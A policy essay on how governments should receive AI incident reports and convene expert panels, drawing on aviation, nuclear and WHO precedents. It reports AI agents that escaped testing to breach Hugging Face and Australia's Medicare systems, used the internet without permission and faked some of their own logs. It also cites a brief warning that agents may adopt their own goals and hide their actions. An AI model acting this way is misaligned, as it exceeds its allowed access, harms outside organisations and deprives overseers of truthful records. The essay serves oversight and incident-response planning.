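A government with an activation threshold of level 3 would have opened an emergency response to the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, the day after OpenAI made the connection. In the Australian case, it would have done so on 11 September, when staff first read the email, and the prime minister's office would not have had to wait another eight days. The scale could not have shortened the 83 days before the email arrived.

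The exercise also shows some faults in the scale. A final grade of 4 puts the Hugging Face incident level with one that killed someone, which seems too high. The grade is that high because it counts the version OpenAI overlooked, which may not have been doing anything harmful. Counting only systems known to have broken their limits would probably lower it to 3. The scale also doesn't specify when to start timing a loss of control. If timing started when the agents first reached the internet, the action grade would have been 4 on 20 July. The minimum for essential services covers only companies, so planners would have to extend it to public agencies, as the table does for Medicare.

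### What better triggers would cost

A narrow pre-harm trigger need not produce many reports. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems, according to its testimony at the CalMatters hearing. A duty to report every such entry would have meant one report per 47,000 logs. OpenAI's search of its records, which turned up the Medicare breach, covered billions of test and training runs by the company's count. Even one reportable entry per million runs would mean 1,000 reports per billion, although many would share a cause.

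The trigger for weapons advice would be harder to keep narrow. Somebody has to decide whether an answer about chemistry was expert-level help, and a cautious company might report every borderline conversation. GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses as well as incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Including internal use should take little effort, but near misses could overwhelm a small office, since a working filter may block agents all day. Criterion 8 sets a reasonable limit, because it counts only near misses that could have been severe and that other developers could repeat.

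Grouping can reduce the workload as well as add to it. Gomez and colleagues describe the grouping rule in DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, as covering a rolling six months. Suppose a faulty update causes three failures at a bank within that period, each affecting a different 4% of its customers. None reaches DORA's 10% threshold, but together they affect 12%, so the bank sends the regulator one report about the update.

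With AI it is harder to say what counts as the same cause. If "the model made something up" is enough, almost every chatbot error belongs to a single ongoing incident. The length of the window matters too. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission 46 days before the Hugging Face attack. That gap is longer than the framework's 30-day window for a shared technical cause but well within DORA's six months. I would use the longer window and define the cause strictly, such as the same model or the same test environment. A developer can check that by itself, but comparing behaviour across companies requires a central body that receives reports from all of them.

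Alarms triggered by a change in rate need the least paperwork, since a company could send one figure a month. But a company that improves its detection will report a higher rate even if users are no worse off, so regulators would need to know about every change in method. The starting rate also becomes the accepted one. If OpenAI's alarm went off at a 10% rise, another 50,000 people a week could show signs of a crisis before the company had to tell anyone.

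Rate alarms may work better for agents than for psychological harm. A developer could count how often its agents try to connect to addresses outside their approved list, and a sudden jump would be a warning even if nobody yet understood what the agents were doing. The count would have to come from network equipment that the agents can't reach, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own logs.

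## Getting reports to governments in time

A reporting trigger has no effect until someone at the company acts on it, and that person has reasons to wait. A candid report describes what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information helps people prevent the next incident, but it also helps plaintiffs or prosecutors show what the company knew and when.

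Companies tell governments about other people's weaknesses more readily than about their own. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies confirmed that AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The developers did not have to admit any failure of their own to make these disclosures. The agencies assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

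The Medicare breach was OpenAI's own failure. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report. By then, OpenAI's security team had had a written record of the breach for about three weeks. Altman may not have known about it. If so, a good relationship between leaders can't replace a procedure that requires staff to pass the news on.

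### Washington's demand and Emil Michael's process

In its October statement, the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents at once and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 15 October, at its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Two days later, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting. He also rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026).

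Michael told the Force on 12 November that he was making progress on national reporting standards, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Accounts of that meeting give no deadline, form or telephone number.

Meanwhile, NIST, the NSA and CISA have opened voluntary channels for reporting incidents and near misses, under the practices they published in October. A developer could soon have to choose between those three agencies, Michael's process, the police and up to three state offices. Choosing the wrong one can delay a report by days, as happened with the Medicare email. Nuclear regulators avoid this with a single operations centre that is staffed day and night and passes each call on to whoever needs it. An AI reporting process needs the same kind of centre, whichever agency runs it.

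The EU is debating a similar question about reports of cybersecurity and data incidents. Lawmakers were considering a single EU-wide reporting portal, but on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to seek a national entry point in each country instead, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). National offices are closer to the victims and speak their language, but an AI agent can act in several countries in one afternoon, so the offices would have to exchange reports almost as fast as they receive them. The Council's position includes measures to coordinate cross-border notices. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can begin.

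### Whom the liability proposal would protect

At the same November meeting, the Force proposed that regulators be more lenient with some companies after cyber incidents, though accounts differ on which companies. Bloomberg, as relayed in Arabic by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, cited an unnamed official who said the Force had urged agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer. The report said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

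Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. It quotes the Force's statement about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Reuters also reports that the Force discussed how critical infrastructure companies could come forward about attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's version is probably right, because the Force's own words describe a victim. On that reading, Hugging Face would get relief and OpenAI would not, at least for what its agents did to others.

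Relief for victims is still useful, since a hospital that expects a fine for weak security has a reason to keep an attack quiet. But relief also gives victims less reason to invest in security, and regulators would find it hard to check a claim that an AI overwhelmed a victim's defences. Agencies could reduce both problems by giving relief only to companies that reported promptly and had kept up basic defences.

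A developer's lawyers could also reasonably worry that a report to Michael might reach prosecutors. The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the White House Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department plans guidance on prosecuting unlawful AI-related conduct, which would be a natural place to say how it will treat companies that report themselves.

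The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from claims under wiretapping and surveillance law when they monitor their networks for threats. Much of the sharing of threat information depends on the act, which was due to expire in December 2026.

### Bills in Congress

A federal agency's promise not to punish a company does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over its claims about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas followed nine days later. Only Congress could protect the contents of a report from federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs, or attach new penalties to a nationwide duty to report.

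Bills on AI incident reporting, including the FRONTIER Act, would be the way to get reports to governments in time. The Force was still weighing mandatory reporting in October, so it had no general federal duty to build on. Earlier bills were much milder. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses. A House bill that year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST add AI weaknesses to the national database of software vulnerabilities. Neither became law. Both aimed to build up knowledge over time and would not have alerted officials while an agent was still running.

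### Australia's review

Australia has moved closer than the US government to a legal duty to report, though it has not yet drafted one. The prime minister's department led a rapid review of the Medicare breach with five other bodies, including the Signals Directorate and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). So outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

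The recommendation on reporting is softer than many headlines suggested. It tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and cyber incidents caused by agents. The firmer commitment came in a separate announcement the same day. The government said that it would legislate, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia:

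- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The announcement does not specify which companies the duties cover, what "rapidly" means or when the duties start. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics reports that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would first prescribe a proper way to send a notice, a modest step that directly addresses the problem of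 the email to a public inbox.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting is now voluntary. Their support commits them to little while the threshold and deadline have not been set. It may also be sincere, because a company that discloses alone takes all the bad publicity, while a rule would make its competitors disclose too.

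The review also recommended options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, the offence could apply when a model does something harmful and its developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to break in. But the offence would also make incident reports legally riskier for companies to write, since a report might show which reasonable steps the company had skipped.

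The government has only partly dealt with that conflict. The review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and HeadTopics says companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement does not mention limits on how officials may use a report's contents. Australia already has a model in the Cyber Security Act 2024, which restricts what the National Cyber Security Coordinator may do with information that companies volunteer about a cyberattack.

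A parliamentary committee suggested relying less on the company's decision. In a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert might have told Australia about the Medicare breach in August. It is less clear whether one would have helped in early July, when OpenAI's own responders had the logs and misread them. An American company would also have to agree to let a foreign government's experts in, or Australia would have to make this a condition of doing business in Australia.

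### A 24-hour notice

Researchers have proposed a 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, modelled on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and biological research. But US rules in those fields require faster reporting of the worst events.

| Field | Event | First notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediately, to the accident investigators | 10 days after an accident |
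| Nuclear power | Declared emergency | 15 minutes to state and local authorities, one hour to the NRC | 60 days |
| Biological research | Theft, loss or release of a listed dangerous germ or toxin | Immediately on discovery | 7 days |

AI developers have some claim to more time than pilots because they can take longer to discover an incident. OpenAI needed nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the clock would start only on discovery, and a phone call then takes minutes. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, 24 hours is a generous deadline when other organisations have the same flaw.

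The choice between a one-day and a three-day deadline matters more while a test is running or about to restart than after an incident is over. Australia's notice was delayed by months, and the shorter deadline would have brought it forward by only two days. But OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. Under a one-day rule that covered control incidents without outside victims, an official would have heard by 6 July and could have asked, before the restart, what had changed. Under a three-day rule, the notice could have arrived as late as 8 July, when the agents were already on the internet.

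Early reports contain more mistakes, but a reporting system can allow for them, as it does in nuclear power. Plants telephone the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with what they know, update the report as they learn more, and can retract it if the event turns out not to have qualified. Retractions are routine, so operators have little reason to delay the call until they have investigated. An AI rule could likewise excuse honest mistakes in a first notice and penalize only companies that fail to report or deliberately lie.

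A first notice also has to be short enough to write in an hour. It should say:

- whether the AI system is still running, and who can stop it;
- which outside organisations it may have reached;
- whom to call, meaning a person with authority to pause a test;
- what the company doesn't know yet.

The first line should say plainly that an AI agent got into a system, which OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did not.

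Officials don't have to publish reports as quickly as they receive them. In the cryptography case, the agencies and companies assessed the findings before the public heard of them, which avoided a panic about bank security. But a government might use the delay to withhold bad news, particularly about a company it wants to protect. A fixed publication date would limit that risk, and officials could still leave out details that would help attackers. Victims should hear as soon as the government does, because they can change passwords and close connections while officials are still reading the report.

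### What aviation protects, and what it punishes

Aviation has the longest experience of waiving punishment in exchange for information. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

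The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such events, but they were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details, then send out warnings. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within 10 days can escape a fine or suspension even if the FAA finds out some other way. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has caught breaking a rule in the previous five years.

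NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received roughly two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to somebody who cannot punish them. The volume of reports is weaker evidence that the system made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports also don't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to send.

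Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI companies than for American pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report about an agent that took over a software server would immediately reveal which company was involved. The NASA model fits individual engineers better. A researcher who saw an agent using the internet without permission, as one OpenAI team did in May, could tell a neutral body without identifying the company to a regulator. That body could then warn other developers to look for the same behaviour.

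For companies, the closer comparison is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, under which an airline that reports its own violation can avoid a fine if it stops the violation and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. It told the FAA that it had stopped, but it kept flying them for more than a week, on 1,451 flights, and the responsible FAA supervisor allowed it to. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine the following year, after two of its own inspectors had raised the alarm.

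The programme failed there because the regulator accepted the airline's word, much as the Super Intelligence Force relayed Anthropic's assurance in October. In an AI version, protection should therefore begin only after someone outside the company confirms that the system has stopped.

Aviation also keeps its confidential reporting system separate from its mandatory one. An airline that has a crash must tell investigators immediately, and a report to NASA does not replace that notice. A similar system for AI would require developers to notify the government whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, with penalties for failing to report, and would provide a confidential channel for near misses and smaller lapses. Officials could agree not to use a company's account in a compulsory notice as evidence against it, while keeping the right to use its logs and to require compensation for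 victims. Developers would then have less reason to stay silent but would still be liable for carelessness. Some might still hesitate to report, because the notice would show prosecutors where in the logs to look.

### When there is no company to ask

All these rules assume that a developer holds the logs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is less and less true, because people run open models and AI agents on their own machines. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that changes its strategy as it spreads. If such a worm got loose, no AI company would have a record of it, so the first reports would have to come from victims and independent researchers.

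Those people also need somewhere to report. Hugging Face knew in July that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. Under the October federal practices, developers should set up inbound reporting channels, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A victim could use one to ask a developer whether its agents were responsible. A government office that could ask every developer at once would be quicker, and it could also match a victim's evidence with a developer's report.

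### Warnings between governments

The model for international warnings is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which countries adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The convention applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the accident's time, place and nature. It must then supply further details, such as the likely cause and the weather, as they become available. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours.

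The duty to notify starts when a release is likely, before any harm occurs. But the country responsible judges whether the release matters, and the convention sets no penalty for getting that wrong. In autumn 2017 monitors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source and did not notify anyone under the convention.

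The monitors at least gave the other countries evidence to cite. AI has no equivalent, so an AI convention would depend more on honesty than the nuclear one does. It would also depend on domestic reporting, because a government cannot warn its neighbours about an incident that its own companies have not reported to it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to Australia directly, which was reasonable for a small breach. But a company has no authority to speak for its government if the target is another country's power grid or army.

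The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for this channel than the nuclear convention. The two countries promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, because each wanted to keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. An American AI agent that accidentally entered a Chinese utility's control system would look very much like an American cyberattack, and Chinese officials might have only hours to decide how to respond.

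Telling Beijing that the agent had acted on its own would help only if Beijing believed it, and a spy agency that had been caught would make the same claim. Washington could make the claim more credible by stopping the agent while the Chinese watched their own networks, or by handing over the part of the logs that concerned the Chinese system. Both would be easier if the two governments had agreed beforehand on what evidence to exchange and which incidents call for a warning.

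A channel between governments also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Military leaders can refuse calls to show anger, so an AI incident channel may work better between technical staff who test it every week, with a rule that answering a call concedes nothing.

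## How existing expert panels are convened

An official who receives an AI incident report will often need independent experts to judge it. Planners of an AI council can compare three standing arrangements for calling in experts: the World Health Organization's emergency committee, the British government's emergency science group and the EU's scientific panel on AI.

### The World Health Organization's emergency committee

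The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes its emergency committee under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The process starts with national health officials, who have 48 hours to assess an urgent event by asking four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
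4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must report four diseases whatever the answers: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

The two-out-of-four rule lets officials report an event before they know how serious it is. A version for AI would have worked well on 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could yet say how much damage they had done, but the event was unusual and could have spread to other companies, so two of the four answers would have been yes. The rule's weakness is the word "unusual", because after the run of cases that developers disclosed in 2026, an official applying the test today might call the next one routine.

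After a notification, WHO's Director-General decides whether to convene the committee, using his own judgement and with no deadline. He picks the members, usually about 15, from a roster of experts, and at least one should be nominated by the country where the event began. They meet in private, usually by video. They see the information WHO has collected and hear a presentation from the affected country, but they can't demand data.

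The Director-General asks the committee whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. He makes the decision after hearing the committee's advice. If he declares an emergency, he can issue temporary recommendations on matters such as border screening. Countries don't have to follow these recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them.

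The system can move quickly. In April 2009, a week after the United States reported two cases of a new swine influenza in California, the committee met for the first time and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. WHO kept the members' names secret for more than a year, saying this would shield them from pressure. But when journalists reported that some of WHO's influenza advisers had ties to drug companies, outsiders couldn't check whether any of them were on the committee. WHO now publishes the names.

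The process went worse for Covid-19. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the committee first met 22 days later, on 22 January 2020. The members were divided, and were still divided after continuing the next day at the request of Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. Several thought it too early to declare an emergency because the choice was "restrictive and binary", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros did not declare an emergency until the evening of 30 January, after reconvening the committee. By then China had reported 7,711 confirmed cases, about 14 times the 557 reported at the time of the first meeting.

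An independent review requested by WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that the COVID-19 outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one. It is much less clear that an earlier declaration would have saved many lives, because most governments did little in February, after the emergency had been declared.

The 2022 mpox outbreak tested the Director-General's power to decide alone. The committee first met on 23 June, about six weeks after Britain reported a cluster of cases, and advised against declaring an emergency. There were then about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. A month later there were more than 16,000 in 75 countries, and the committee was still split, nine to six against a declaration. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.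 The disagreement by then caused no delay, because the final decision was clearly his.

Countries amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a higher level for a disease that is spreading widely, or may do so, and could overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Negotiators also considered an "early action alert" below the existing level, much like the one the committee wanted in 2020, but left it out, so a committee with doubts about a new outbreak still has no option short of an emergency.

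### Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. When Britain faces an emergency that calls for scientific advice, the government activates the group, normally through COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that runs the national response. The government's chief scientific adviser chairs SAGE and invites experts on the problem. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the group included nuclear and radiation specialists, who advised that Britons did not need to leave Tokyo. In 2020 the chief scientific adviser brought in epidemiologists, virologists and behavioural scientists. Outside experts take part unpaid and in a personal capacity, alongside government scientists.

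SAGE tries to agree on a common view and on how confident its members are in it. The chief scientific adviser then takes that view to COBR, where ministers weigh it against cost, law and politics and decide policy.

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no numerical threshold for activation, so it can meet before anyone has declared an emergency. It held a precautionary meeting on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, the day the WHO's emergency committee first met and two days before ministers discussed the virus in COBR. It met more than 100 times over two years.

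SAGE convened early, but Britain still locked down late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, examined why in reports published in July 2024 and November 2025. It praised the quality of SAGE's work and the speed at which the scientists produced it, and found several faults in the system around them:

- **Unclear questions.** The government often didn't tell SAGE what it was trying to achieve. Scientists can estimate how many people will die under a given set of restrictions, but they can't say which restrictions are best until ministers decide what they want to avoid.
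- **Groupthink.** Before the pandemic, advisers had too little freedom to express dissenting views, and ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge it enough. The Inquiry recommended "red teams" of outsiders to attack the prevailing assumptions.
- **Narrow membership.** Participants came largely through the existing networks of government science. The Inquiry recommended recruiting experts openly and representing the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

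The Inquiry also found that "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, had affected the timing of restrictions but had no basis in behavioural science. It cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave.

Slow data made matters worse. On 13 March SAGE noted that its modellers' figures were five to seven days old and that Britain probably had more cases than the committee had thought. Later estimates suggest that cases were then doubling about every three days. At that rate, after a lag of five to seven days, the true number is three to five times the reported one. An AI agent can copy itself or move between networks in minutes, so experts working from the previous day's logs could be even further behind.

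SAGE became more open under pressure. The government named the participants only in May 2020 and started publishing minutes regularly at the end of that month, four months after the first meeting. By then The Guardian had reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended some meetings. Participants disagreed about whether he had influenced the discussion, and the public could not judge without minutes or a list of attendees.

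### The EU's scientific panel and its qualified alerts

The EU already has an expert panel for AI. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can raise an alarm without being convened. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most are academics, and they serve two-year terms that can be renewed. The members include Charlotte Stix, whose three degrees of lost control were described earlier, and they have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

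The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. No member may work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. WHO's committee, by contrast, should include an expert nominated by the country where the outbreak started. An insider can explain the data but has a reason to play down the danger. The EU rule avoids this conflict of interest but excludes the people who know the models best.

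The alarm is called a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the panel may send one to the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

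Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert on suspicion alone, before anyone is harmed. But the risk must be "concrete", which seems to rule out general worries about a type of model, and the article sets no threshold of countries or victims for a risk "at Union level". The test applies to a model, not an incident. It could probably cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear that the panel could send an alert about the internal research model, because the Act may not cover such models.

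An alert would go through four steps.

1. Members draft it. It must give the facts, the reasons and a contact point at the provider.
2. A simple majority of the whole panel votes for it, which means at least 31 of 60.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it.
4. The Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and starts to act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the provider to change something, which are the Commission's ordinary enforcement powers.

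The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. One third of the members (20 of 60) must agree, and only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a task, can make the request. The AI Office has two weeks to process the request and can refuse it.

If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see it, so at least 28 of the 31 people needed to pass an alert would vote on evidence they had not seen. The restriction protects trade secrets, and the three could presumably describe the danger in general terms. But members who can't see the evidence have good reason to abstain, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against because an alert needs a majority of the whole panel.

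The timetable is slow for an emergency. Suppose three experts suspect on 1 March that a model is helping people to make a nerve agent, and 17 colleagues immediately back a request for documents. The AI Office could take until 15 March to process the request. If the company then gets a week to answer and the panel needs three days to study the reply and vote, the panel sends its alert on 25 March, and the Office has until 8 April to decide. The panel could skip the documents and send an alert at once, since suspicion is enough, but the decision could still take until 15 March. Two weeks is the maximum, and the Office could act the same day.

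The Commission pays a rapporteur or contributor for a task that the AI Office has requested. The regulation also lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative but provides no pay for that, so the experts with the most reason to distrust the Office's judgement have to prepare alerts unpaid.

### Has the panel used its alert?

There was no public sign of a qualified alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, covers the panel's work since October and does not mention one. An unpublished alert might still exist. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests, but the rules are unclear about whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation.

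The panel did take part in the response to the breakouts. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Its members then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU, and the changes each company had made as a result.

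That meeting came 80 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The AI Office did not wait for the panel and sent its first formal requests to providers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An alert in July would have added little, because the Office already knew of the attack and could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August.

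The alert would matter more if the Office had missed a danger or preferred to ignore it. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so 60 outside experts could notice things it had no time to look for. But the experts would need information, and the panel's rules don't oblige the Office to pass on the serious incident reports it receives from providers.

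Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the Office's requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also asked for the means to verify what providers say about their own models. This would help the panel as much as the Office, since the panel's requests also produce only the provider's account.

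### The three models compared

| Question | WHO emergency committee | SAGE (Britain) | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The Director-General's judgement, usually after a country's notification | An emergency that needs scientific advice; no fixed threshold | For an alert, reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level or an unrecognised systemic-risk model |
| Who convenes it? | The Director-General | The government, normally through COBR | Members can start an alert themselves; the Commission assigns other tasks |
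| How fast does it meet? | No deadline; 7 days after the first report in 2009, 22 days in 2020 | No deadline; two days before ministers first met on Covid-19 | No deadline; 80 days after OpenAI's announcement in 2026 |
| Who sits on it? | About 15 experts from a roster, including one nominated by the affected country | Whoever the chief scientific adviser invites | 60 named experts, none tied to an AI provider |
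| What does it see? | WHO's data and the affected country's presentation | Government data, which can be days old | Public evidence; three members at most see what the Commission obtains from a provider |
| Does it advise or decide? | Advises; the Director-General decides | Advises; ministers decide | Advises, but the AI Office must process an alert within two weeks |
| What does it publish? | Members' names and a statement after each meeting | Minutes and papers, late at first | Names, declarations of interest, opinions; unclear for alerts |

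### Failures they share

None of the three has a deadline for its first meeting, so each meets only when somebody decides that an event is bad enough. That decision tends to come late, because the evidence that would justify a meeting is often what the meeting is supposed to assess. The UN has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September. The 40 experts warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The brief is useful to people writing rules, but it appeared 62 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model it had overlooked only eight days after that announcement.

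A fixed trigger would settle the timing but lead to some unnecessary meetings. A two-hour video call among 10 people uses 20 hours of expert time, which is a small loss even if nine calls in ten turn out to be pointless. A public declaration has much larger consequences. In 2020 several members of the WHO committee were reluctant to declare an emergency partly because of what might follow, such as travel bans and lost trade. Separating the decision to meet from the decision to raise the alarm, as SAGE does, removes most of the reason to hesitate about meeting.

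The alarm usually has no middle level. On the EU panel, three members can ask for a hearing and 20 can seek a request for information, but neither warns anyone. Gomez and colleagues' criteria for international escalation, however, include a milder result, the alert. The argument against a middle level is that a divided committee will nearly always choose it. If WHO had had one in January 2020, its committee would probably have agreed on it on the first day, and governments that did little after a full emergency was declared would have done even less. A middle level is therefore worth having only if it obliges somebody to do something specific, such as preserve logs or check for the same flaw.

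Ministers can also use expert advice to avoid responsibility for their decisions. During the pandemic, British ministers often said that they were "following the science", which made SAGE seem responsible for choices that were theirs. The WHO rule is clearer about who decides, and Tedros had to defend his mpox decision as his own. The EU panel may have too many jobs. If the AI Office acts on an alert, three panel members advise the Commission on what to do, and the Commission can also appoint members to evaluate models on its behalf. The regulation requires the Commission to check for conflicts between an evaluation and a member's other tasks, but an expert who voted for the alert may still find it hard to conclude that it was false.

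Finding independent experts is also harder for AI than for public health, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them work for the companies that build them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's. In an international emergency, the UN, the EU and probably several national governments would all want his advice at the same time.

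## Setting up a rapid assessment council for AI

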